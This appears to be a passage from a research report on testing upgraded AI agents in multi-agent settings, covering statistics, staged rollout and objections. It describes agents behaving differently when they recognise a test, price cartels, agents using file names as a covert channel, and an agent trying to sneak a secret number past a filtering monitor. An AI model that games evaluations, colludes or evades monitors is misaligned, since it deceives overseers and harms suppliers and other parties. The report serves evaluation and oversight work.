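### Partner populations

Testers can run each new version with the same set of other agents, called a partner population, so that only the version being tested changes. This would have shown whether Opus 5.5 or its new rivals ended the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena.

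DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent games released in 2021, tests agents trained by trial and error by placing them among background agents they never met in training. The tested agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others, much like the first upgraded agent in a market. Melting Pot scores only the tested agents' average reward, so an upgrade that exploited the background agents would look like progress. A test for social regressions would also have to record what happened to the background agents.

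A partner agent can adapt during a test even when its model and instructions are fixed. A supplier's agent, for example, still remembers the current negotiation and responds to it. The tester should clear the partner's memory between episodes, unless the test is meant to measure how a relationship develops over many deals. Otherwise, the partner's memories of the first version tested can affect how it treats the second.

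Keeping the same partners for years is harder with rented models. When Ma, Yang and Kästner wrote, OpenAI planned to withdraw four of their five models within about a year, and had twice updated another service without changing its name. Testers can avoid this problem with open-weight models, because they can store the files. But a population of only old open-weight models will gradually stop resembling the agents that companies meet. Testers can add newer partners at each release and keep some old ones, as long as they test both versions of the upgraded agent with the whole set.

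### The same agents alone and together

A poor group result may come from the interaction, or from something each agent would have done alone. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) separated the two by putting the same questions to isolated models and to groups. They asked for agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with 90 statements on moral issues, such as whether it is right to harm a few people to help many. Six models rated each statement 12 times alone. Groups of six then discussed each statement 12 times, for four rounds each time.

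The isolated models received the same instructions as the groups, including the claim that they were part of a group. Otherwise, a difference between the two might have come from the wording alone.

For most models, the answers agents gave alone did not reliably predict the group's answers. Group answers often moved towards the ends of the scale. A language model that classified the agents' stated reasons attributed 62.8 percent of Claude 3.5 Haiku's relevant responses to peer pressure, compared with 0.2 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's. Replacing one model with another could therefore change how a group reaches agreement.

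The study has no group outcome in the sense of W, because a more extreme moral opinion is not in itself better or worse. The agents also had no tools or saved memory. When Erisken and colleagues reversed the wording of the statements, most models' answers about harming some people to help others shifted considerably even when the models answered alone, so the scores don't measure stable views.

The design is still useful for upgrades if the tester chooses a task with a clear outcome and runs each version both alone and in a group. In Anthropic's hidden-profile task, for example, groups of older models scored more than 60 points lower in accuracy than single agents that had all the facts, while groups of Mythos 5 agents scored about 15 points lower. If a later release widened this gap again, the tester would know to look at how the agents share information rather than how they reason about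 it.

### How far agents move each other

Comparing groups with isolated agents shows that interaction matters, but not how strongly one agent influences another. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measures that influence with the coupling gain. The tester shows an agent a neighbour's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, records the agent's updated opinion, and repeats this with different neighbour opinions. The coupling gain is the slope of the line relating the agent's updated opinion to its neighbour's opinion. If an agent answers 44 when its neighbour's opinion is 20, and 56 when it is 80, it has moved 12 points in response to a change of 60, so its coupling gain is 0.2. An agent that ignores its neighbour scores 0, and one that copies it scores 1.

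A standard model of opinions shows what this would mean for a group. Suppose two agents start at 20 and 80, and in each round they mix the other's latest opinion, with weight γ, and their own original opinion, with weight 1 − γ. They settle at a distance of

60 × (1 − γ) / (1 + γ).

The remaining distance is 44 points with a coupling gain of γ = 0.15 and 24 points with γ = 0.43, the lowest and highest gains that Yang found among five models. One would therefore expect the model with 0.43 to form the most agreeable groups.

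The opposite happened. Yang also measured how far each model moved towards the position of a group that argued in ordinary sentences, then had six copies of each model discuss with each other.

| | Pull of one neighbour's number | Pull of a group's arguments | Final spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | At most 0.01 | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | At most 0.01 | 59 to 76 |
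| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | At most 0.01 | 59 to 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

Across 16 models, those pulled more strongly by a group's arguments tended to have a smaller final spread (correlation −0.70). The measure is informative but not reliable for every model, since one open-weight model moved readily in the short test but stayed divided in discussion. It is less certain that the one-neighbour test ranks models in the reverse order. The rank correlation between the two kinds of pull was −0.48 across 15 models, which could be due to chance.

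A quick test with one partner and numerical messages may therefore mislead a company whose agents will argue in groups. Testers need to measure coupling with the same kind of messages and roughly the same number of partners that the agents will have in deployment. They also need a separate measure of whether agreement is good, because readiness to follow others would help a group pool hidden facts, but it also let o3's imaginary contact list spread through the AI Village.

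Yang adds a check on whether agreement comes from interaction. The tester starts several groups from different average opinions and compares where they finish. When groups of Qwen agents discussed how much of the Earth's surface is water, they ended at about the true figure of 71 percent regardless of their starting average. Groups of DeepSeek agents ended close to their own starting average. The Qwen groups agreed because each agent already tended to give that figure, so testing an agent alone could have predicted the result.

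Testers can also use existing records to estimate how much agents influence each other. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) relates each change in an agent's action to the previous actions of agents it could see and of agents it could not. If the change is related only to the actions of visible agents, the agent is probably responding to what it saw. Agents copied the actions they saw in games that rewarded matching and avoided them in games that punished crowding. A company could apply this method to its logs from before and after an upgrade without inventing any messages.

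Influence may also change when an owner extends an agent's memory. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) suggests that coupling between language models depends only on what is in the current prompt. If so, putting more of the past into the prompt could change how far an agent follows its partners, even if the model stays the same.

### How many episodes

Suppose 80 percent of negotiations succeed with the old version, and the tester wants to detect a fall to 70 percent. Two kinds of error are possible. The test may report a difference when there is none, and testers usually limit this risk to 5 percent. It may also miss a real fall, and a common target is to detect it 80 percent of the time, which statisticians call 80 percent power. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, each version needs about

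n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent episodes. The number 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Here n = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 episodes per version. Smaller falls take far more.

| Success rate falls from 80% to | Episodes per version |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1,090 |
| 70% | 290 |
| 60% | 78 |
| 50% | 36 |

Andon Labs ran 12 simulations per model. By this formula, it would have needed about 19 to have an 80 percent chance of confirming its cartel result, even if the true rates were exactly the 33 and 75 percent it observed.

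Bhardwaj gives a lower figure of about 100 trials to detect a ten-point fall with 90 percent power. One way to get this figure is to assume that the old version's success rate is known to be 90 percent and to test only for a decline. A tester who has to measure both versions needs more trials.

The cost of testing varies widely. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15. At that rate, 580 episodes would cost $2,900 to $8,700, and more if each episode involves several agents. But Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost $227 in total, or about three cents each.

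Sequential testing can save money by stopping once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. It reduced the number of trials by 78 percent in Bhardwaj's experiments. The stopping rule has to be fixed in advance, because a tester who checks after every ten episodes and stops at the first significant difference will raise false alarms far more than 5 percent of the time.

Bhardwaj also condenses each run into a "fingerprint" of the agent's tool use, reasoning and output, and reports that fingerprints detected 86 percent of changes, while pass/fail results detected none. A changed fingerprint shows that an agent behaves differently, but not that anyone is worse off, so fingerprints are better for deciding where to look than for deciding whether an upgrade passes.

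### Rounds and episodes

The formula counts independent episodes, and the rounds within one episode are not independent. If two agents fall out in round 20, they will probably still be defecting in round 21. Suppose any two rounds of the same episode have a correlation of ρ. Then m rounds carry as much information as

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent observations. For 500 rounds and a correlation of 0.5, this is 500 / 250.5, or about two. Longer episodes hardly help, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ. To detect the fall from 80 to 70 percent in the share of cooperative rounds, the tester would need about 145 such episodes per version.

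Treating the 500 rounds as separate observations would make the margin of error about 16 times too small. A comparison of two identical versions would then appear significant about nine times in ten, and a single episode of each version would wrongly seem more than enough.

The Memory Curse results show how much the correlation between rounds in the same run can vary. This correlation is roughly the variance between runs divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average cooperation rate. In one version of the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2 percent with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. The correlation was therefore about 0.96, and each run of 500 rounds gave barely more information than a single observation. With an average of 20 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the steadier trust game results, the correlation is under 0.02 and each run is worth more than 50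 observations. These estimates are rough because each comes from only three runs, but a tester can use a pilot study like this to decide whether to pay for longer runs or more of them.

### Reading the result

A test that finds no significant fall does not show that the upgrade is safe. Suppose the success rate over 290 episodes per version is 80 percent with the old agent and 78 percent with the new one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 9. If the owner can tolerate a fall of up to 10 points, the upgrade passes. If the limit is 5 points, the result is inconclusive, and the owner needs more episodes before deciding. The owner should set both this limit and W before the test.

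Testing many configurations separately also produces false alarms. With 13 independent comparisons at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one is 49 percent. Detecting a ten-point fall in each configuration would take 580 episodes per configuration, or 7,540 in total. The tester can use fewer episodes by spreading 290 per version across all 13 configurations, about 22 in each, and testing the average difference. This can detect a general decline but not one confined to a single configuration, so the tester should run new episodes on any configuration that looks unusually bad.

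### Agents that recognise a test

Running more episodes does not correct the error that arises when agents behave differently because they think they are being tested. The error is worst when the two versions differ in how often they recognise a test. Suppose deals succeed 95 percent of the time when an agent of either version recognises the test. When it doesn't, they succeed 80 percent of the time with the old version and 70 percent with the new one.

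| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the agent recognises the test | 30% | 60% |
| Success when it does | 95% | 95% |
| Success when it does not | 80% | 70% |
| Measured success | 84.5% | 85% |

The test shows a slight improvement, but the success rate will fall by 10 points in ordinary use. Running thousands of episodes would only make the tester more confident in this wrong result.

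Discarding the episodes in which an agent says it may be in a test only partly solves the problem, because an agent can suspect a test without saying so. The agent may also be more suspicious in some situations than in others, and the remaining episodes would then no longer represent the original mix of situations.

A better check is to vary the cues that suggest a test, as peralice did with Fable 5.1 and 5.2. A tester could run both versions on a group task with and without a label that describes it as part of a benchmark. If the label changes W much more for the new version, the tester should not trust a small improvement in the unlabelled runs, since some agents will have guessed that they were being tested.

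In a group test, an agent that tells its partners the market looks simulated can make them suspicious too, which affects the whole episode. Testers should therefore record recognition of the simulation for each episode as well as for each agent. If the set of partners is published, it could also become as familiar to later models as Vending-Bench was to Fable 5.2.

Real records make more convincing tests than invented companies. Using Chawla and Koul's method, a tester can start with an actual exchange of messages, change the names and prices to protect the parties, and let the agents continue from there. A limited live trial is even more convincing because the deals are real and the agents have no test to recognise. But a live trial could harm real suppliers. The old version also has to keep handling a random share of the orders over the same weeks, or the owner can't separate the upgrade's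 effect from drift.

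## What pre-deployment interaction testing should cover

An owner has to decide which changes to test, which groups of agents to test them in, and whose outcomes to measure. Several published proposals address parts of this decision. Some test groups of agents and others compare an old version with a new one, but few do both.

### Published proposals

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has proposed testing groups of agents in four stages (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*). The agents first run through simplified scenarios in a simulation, then under realistic constraints in a sandbox, an environment cut off from real systems. The third stage is a small pilot with extra human supervision, and the fourth is full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the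 stage before, the testers find out why before they continue. The aim is to find serious faults while the harm is still small and reversible.

Reid and colleagues regard an agent with a new tool as effectively a different agent, because small changes can alter how a whole group behaves. If so, a passing result for the old version is weak evidence about the new one. They also warn that a pilot can look better than the full deployment, because extra supervision may hide coordination problems that appear once the supervisors leave.

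The 2025 proposal assumes that one organisation controls every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for the Australian government, also covers agents that belong to different companies. No company can test such a group alone, so the paper suggests that companies sharing a marketplace agree to compulsory joint tests. Without such an agreement, a company can build a range of plausible partner agents and test against those, but the results depend on how closely these match the real ones. The furniture maker would have to test this way unless its suppliers agreed to joint tests.

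In 2025, Hammond and colleagues called for tests with diverse partners and with hostile ones. They expected commercial secrecy to hinder joint tests and suggested that governments could help arrange them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says companies that deploy agents should test how the agents behave together, even if each has passed alone. It also describes the safety of multi-agent systems as an area of ongoing research.

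These proposals include little about how to compare two versions. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) gives rules for doing so, though for a single agent that proposes changes to itself. Testers freeze the new version and try it on cases that nobody used to develop it. The new version must beat the current one on at least one stated goal by a margin set in advance, and it must not fall more than a stated amount below a fixed reference version on any ability the owner wants to protect.

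The fixed reference prevents small losses from adding up. Suppose an owner accepts a fall of up to 4 points in W at each upgrade. If testers compare each version only with the one before, five upgrades can lower W from 80 to 60 without failing a test. If testers compared each version with the original, the second upgrade would fail because W would have fallen by 8 points.

These rules can test for social regressions if the owner treats W as a protected ability. That extension is an inference, and Lonkar checked the rules only in a statistical simulation, not on working agents.

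### The coverage list

The table combines the two approaches and gives the support for each item.

| What to cover | Reason | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the upgrade changes, and every resource, channel and counterpart the agent shares | An agent can affect others only through something they share | Telephone record, reported incidents |
| Each change alone, and all changes together | Changes that do little harm alone may do a lot together | Telephone and vehicle records; largely inference for agents |
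| One owner upgraded, some upgraded, all upgraded | Harm can appear in one of these cases and not in the others | Theory, memory experiments, fuel prices |
| Partners that are copies of the new version | Copies tend to make the same choice at the same time | Experiments on crowding |
| Partners that are older versions | Owners upgrade at different times | Memory experiments; inference for new models |
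| Partners from other makers | Some models refuse a cartel that others join | Simulated shops, with few runs |
| Dishonest partners | An upgrade can make an agent easier to cheat | One clear case in a simulated shop |
| Several group sizes | Results for 10 agents may not hold for 80 | Experiments on conventions and shared code |
| Runs long enough for history to build up | The damage can grow over hundreds of rounds | Memory experiments |
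| Separate results for owners, users and outsiders | One party's gain can hide another's loss | Theory, pricing experiments |

The list of changes should include side effects. More reasoning fills the context window sooner, and Andon Labs suspects this shortened Opus 4.8's memory. A new tool can also change an agent that never uses it, because the agent's software usually puts a description of the tool in the prompt. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* therefore recommends that test substitutes for tools reproduce both the tool's output and the effect of its description on the agent's reasoning.

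The list of channels should include every place where one agent can write and another can read. In the security tests that Anderson describes, OpenAI's agents used file names as a message board, a channel that would not appear on a list of official messaging tools.

Copies of the same model can behave very similarly. Anthropic reports that when 30 agents on one model started a programming project together, 18 gave their line of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another of its examples, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time. Anthropic expects less uniformity in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and owners. Testers should therefore run some copies with identical instructions and memories and others with varied ones.

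The proportions of different partners matter as well as the kinds. Huang and colleagues had a moderator agent choose between two repairs for a faulty phone after hearing from seven agents who favoured one repair and three who favoured the other. In two versions of the experiment, with eight runs in total, the moderator's instructions gave it an initial preference for the minority's choice. It switched to the majority's choice in seven runs, including all four in which the majority was wrong. A test with a single mix of partners could therefore make the same moderator appear to have good judgment or to be too easily swayed, depending on whether the majority was right.

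Testers can also introduce faults deliberately. Reid and colleagues suggest adding a malfunctioning agent, cutting a communication channel or giving two agents contradictory goals, because rare failures may never appear in ordinary runs. In the follow-up, they point out that one example can show that an agent is able to do something, but no number of examples can rule that ability out. A dishonest partner in a test should therefore be a capable model instructed to cheat, not just a script that cheats in one way.

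Before trusting a pass, testers should check that the test can fail. They could instruct the old purchasing agent to mention every past late delivery and see whether W falls. If it doesn't, the test is too short or too small, or it measures the wrong thing. Software developers call this mutation testing, and Bhardwaj notes that common tools for evaluating agents lack it.

### One release worked through

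Suppose the furniture maker plans two changes to its purchasing agent. The agent will see all past orders instead of the last ten, and a new tool will let it message suppliers' agents at any time instead of only when it places an order. When tested alone, the agent scores the same or higher with either change or both.

The company defines W as the percentage of orders that arrive on time and without a dispute, and decides in advance to reject any upgrade that lowers W by more than 5 percentage points. The results in the table are invented.

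| | No messaging tool | Messaging tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Last ten orders visible** | 80 | 78 |
| **All orders visible** | 76 | 55 |

Longer memory alone costs 4 points and messaging alone costs 2, so each change passes. If the two effects simply added up, the changes together would cost 6 points and W would be 74. The interaction is the difference between the actual result and that prediction:

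I = W(both) − W(memory) − W(messaging) + W(neither)

= 55 − 76 − 78 + 80 = −19.

An interaction of zero means that the effects add up, and a negative one means that the combination is worse than the sum of the separate effects. Here the total loss is 25 points. Testing each change alone would have revealed 6 of those points and missed the other 19, about three-quarters of the loss.

An agent upgraded only with longer memory can raise old complaints only when it places an order, while one upgraded only with messaging writes more often but knows only about recent orders. An agent with both upgrades can write to any supplier on any day about any delivery in the past two years, and each irritated reply adds to its records.

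The order of the tests also matters, so a tester should try each change on the version of the agent it will be added to. If the company installs the longer memory and then tests the messaging tool on the updated agent, it sees W fall from 76 to 55 and halts the release. But if two teams each test one change on the old agent, both changes pass and the company releases them together.

Not all pairs of changes interact this strongly. Liu and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS-120B in the trust game allow the same calculation with real cooperation rates. The interaction between written reasoning and extending the memory from 2 rounds to 80 is 7.3 − 1.6 − 92.7 + 90.6 = 3.6 points, far smaller than the effect of memory. A test of memory alone would have caught this regression. The model may have reasoned even when told not to, but the result suggests that testers should check for large interactions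 rather than assume they exist.

To decide whether to release both changes, the company can first compare the old version with the complete upgrade. Testing the changes separately is necessary only if the upgrade fails that comparison or if the company might release one change without the other. By the formula in the previous section, about 51 independent trials per version would give the first comparison an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 55. Detecting the interaction itself would take about 165 trials for each of the four versions.

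The four numbers also describe only one market. The company might want to vary how many other buyers have the upgrade (none, some or all), what kind of agent the suppliers use (the same new model, an older one, another maker's or a dishonest one) and the size of the market (small, medium or large). With three upgraded versions, that makes 108 groups, plus 12 groups of old agents for comparison. A covering array, in which every pair of settings appears together in at least one group, needs only 12 of the 108. The company should add the complete rollout if the array omits it.

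W as defined here also omits some of the people affected. If suppliers' agents start to prioritize the buyer that writes to them most often, the furniture maker's orders may arrive on time while a smaller workshop with no agent waits longer. The company should also record suppliers' earnings, other buyers' delivery times and how often staff have to settle disputes.

### Releasing in stages

Testing before release can't reveal every problem, so the owner should introduce the new version to real interactions gradually. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends replaying known failures first, then moving through simulation, sandbox tests and shadow mode to a small live release. In shadow mode, the new agent receives real inputs and decides what it would do, but cannot act.

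The stages differ in whether anyone responds to the new agent, and this determines what each can show about a group.

| Stage | Who responds to the new agent | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of known failures | Nobody | The return of old faults |
| Simulation or sandbox | Test partners | Group outcomes under chosen conditions |
| Shadow mode | Nobody | Bad decisions on real orders |
| Small live release | Real partners | Group outcomes while few owners have upgraded |
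| Wide release | Real partners | Group outcomes as the upgrade spreads |

Shadow mode is a solo test, because suppliers see only the old agent's messages. A new agent could run in shadow mode for months without anyone learning how suppliers would react to it.

A small live release can miss harm caused by the upgrade if the old and new versions deal with the same supplier. Complaints from the new version may lead the supplier's agent to raise its prices for both, so their results would look similar. Assigning each supplier to only one version is safer than splitting its orders between them. With only five suppliers, the comparison would be rough, so the company should also compare each supplier's results before and after it starts dealing with the new version.

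Some harm appears only as an upgrade spreads, as in the Braess example. The owner should therefore measure W again each time the upgrade reaches more agents, and makers who can see many customers' agents should do the same across customers.

The owner needs to set the stopping rule before the release begins. For the purchasing agent, the rule might be to stop if disputes exceed 6 percent of orders or if the average number of messages per order doubles. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for a less realistic simulation. If 2 percent of simulated orders end in a dispute and the factor is 3, the owner should plan for 6 percent. A higher rate in live use would mean that the simulation had missed something.

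Someone other than the upgrade's developers should apply the rule. Reid and colleagues want the people who look for faults to be independent of the development team, or to have incentives to find faults, because developers have deadlines to meet. *EAIR* (2026) applies a similar separation to automated repairs in multi-agent systems. One agent implements a repair, another reviews it, and the repaired system must then pass new behavioural tests and still do its job.

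The owner also needs a way to reverse or limit an upgrade. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which uses robots as its case study, distinguishes between removing a new version immediately, returning it to sandbox or shadow testing, and restricting it to lower-risk settings. The furniture maker could restore the old agent, return the new one to the sandbox, or let it buy only standard goods at list prices. It could also remove the messaging tool and keep the longer memory. In the invented results, this would bring W back to 76 if nothing else had changed.

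Restoring the old agent probably won't undo everything the upgrade changed. Lonkar points out that rollback restores an agent's configuration but cannot undo irreversible actions it took outside the system. The suppliers' agents may still have the complaints in their records and keep their higher opening prices. Sellers that learned to match each other's prices could keep doing so after one of them restores its old agent. In the timber example, W might rise from 55 to 65 instead of 80, and the company would need to repair its relations with suppliers as well as its software.

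Reid and colleagues describe a related problem in the follow-up. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to the $10,000 it had meant to set. The agent checked its limit only when negotiations began, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Restoring an older agent would not cancel the deal, and the seller might already have shipped the goods. Reid and colleagues recommend having the agent confirm its authority just before it commits, and adding a cooling-off period during which either owner can cancel. Early in a release, an owner could also limit the size of each order.

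*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites a Google Cloud proposal to bundle an agent's actions so that people can undo each bundle in one step. This could work well for files and database entries, but it can't restore a supplier's lost trust.

### Objections

Interaction testing may cost more than many upgrades are worth. Running the 12 groups in the covering array and the 12 comparison groups 50 times each takes 1,200 runs. At Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 for a complex run, that is $6,000 to $18,000 per release, and larger groups cost more. The furniture maker could not justify spending this much several times a year.

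A company could start by comparing the old version with the complete upgrade, in 102 runs that cost about $500 to $1,500. A test this small will usually miss rare failures, so a company that can't afford more runs should limit what its agent can commit to. Makers and marketplaces can spread the cost of larger tests over many customers. An upgrade that affects nothing the agent shares with others may need no interaction test.

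Another objection is that nobody knows which agents a new version will meet. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests against a handful of rivals. Six months later it competes with dozens of agents for the same few places, and its earlier results mean little, partly because the arrival of new agents has changed the market.

A comparison of two versions is less exposed to this problem than a single score, because both versions face the same partners. If the market gets harder for everyone, the new version may still be better than the old one. The comparison fails when future partners exploit a weakness that no test partner exploited, so a pass should expire. Reid and colleagues also suggest tracking whether an agent drifts from its own earlier behaviour, which does not require knowing what the rest of the market is doing.

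There is also no agreed standard of good conduct for a group. Anderson describes a tension among avoiding miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Training agents to cooperate may make them more likely to collude, and training them to resist exploitation may make them more aggressive. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 suggests this tension is real, since the more honest model was also much easier to cheat.

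This objection is stronger against a universal certificate of good group behaviour than against one owner's before-and-after test. The owner can set a separate limit for each party instead of adding everyone's gains together. Some limits need no new theory, because price-fixing and fraud are already illegal in many countries. If an upgrade helps buyers but hurts suppliers without breaking the law, publishing the results for each party at least lets others dispute the owner's choice.

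Tests can also lose their value once developers train models to pass them. A model might learn to treat a known set of partners well and behave differently with unfamiliar ones. Anderson warns that adding another model as a grader won't solve this. As long as bad behaviour brings high rewards, training pushes agents to misbehave less visibly or to collude in hiding it.

Lonkar's rule of using fresh cases for the final decision helps. A case stops being fresh once its result has influenced the agent, so testers can keep some partners secret, replace them after use and keep test scores out of training. However, outsiders cannot repeat a test whose partners are secret, and these precautions do not address agents that recognise tests in general.

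The most far-reaching objection is that the rules agents operate under matter more than tests of each agent. Huang and colleagues support this with an experiment in which five agents shared 20 units of computing power. When total requests (R) exceeded 20, each agent received its request multiplied by (20/R)². If every agent requested 4 units, each received 4, but if every agent requested 8, R was 40 and each received only 2.

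The formula makes this a social dilemma. If four agents ask for 4 units each and the fifth asks for 8, R is 24 and each request shrinks to 69 percent. The fifth agent gets about 5.6 units, the others get 2.8 each, and the total falls from 20 to 16.7. Huang and colleagues tried telling agents to put their own work first, telling them to put staying within capacity first, and giving them no stated priority. Putting capacity first reduced the waste but did not end it, even though the agents saw the results of every round. A cap of 4 units per agent would have prevented the waste.

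Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should design the rules of interaction, including audits and safeguards against collusion, rather than rely on instructions to each agent. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly argues that groups can fail because of how they are organised, even if every model is trained successfully. Anthropic partly agrees, observing that people rely on reputation, courts and peer review to deal with liars, and that agents have no equivalent yet. It calls for redesigning such systems for agents, but also for training environments that teach agents to get along.

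This objection is largely right for a resource with an owner, such as a server or a booking system, because limiting requests takes less effort than testing every new model for flooding. But the furniture maker cannot impose rules on its suppliers, and when two companies bargain, there may be no one with authority over both to set rules. Testing its own agent is then one of the few things the furniture maker can do.

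Testing should also cover the rules imposed on agents. The $80 fee in Huang and colleagues' queue experiment did not clearly help the agent that the others were shutting out. A rule that works now may also fail after an upgrade. In another experiment by the same team, one agent tried to pass a secret number to a second while a third blocked any message that seemed to contain numerical information. The number never got through in ten runs, because the sender's hints were either obvious enough to block or too vague to understand. All three agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A more capable sender and receiver might find a hint that passes the filter and can still be understood, so whoever runs such a filter should retest it when the agents on either side of it change.
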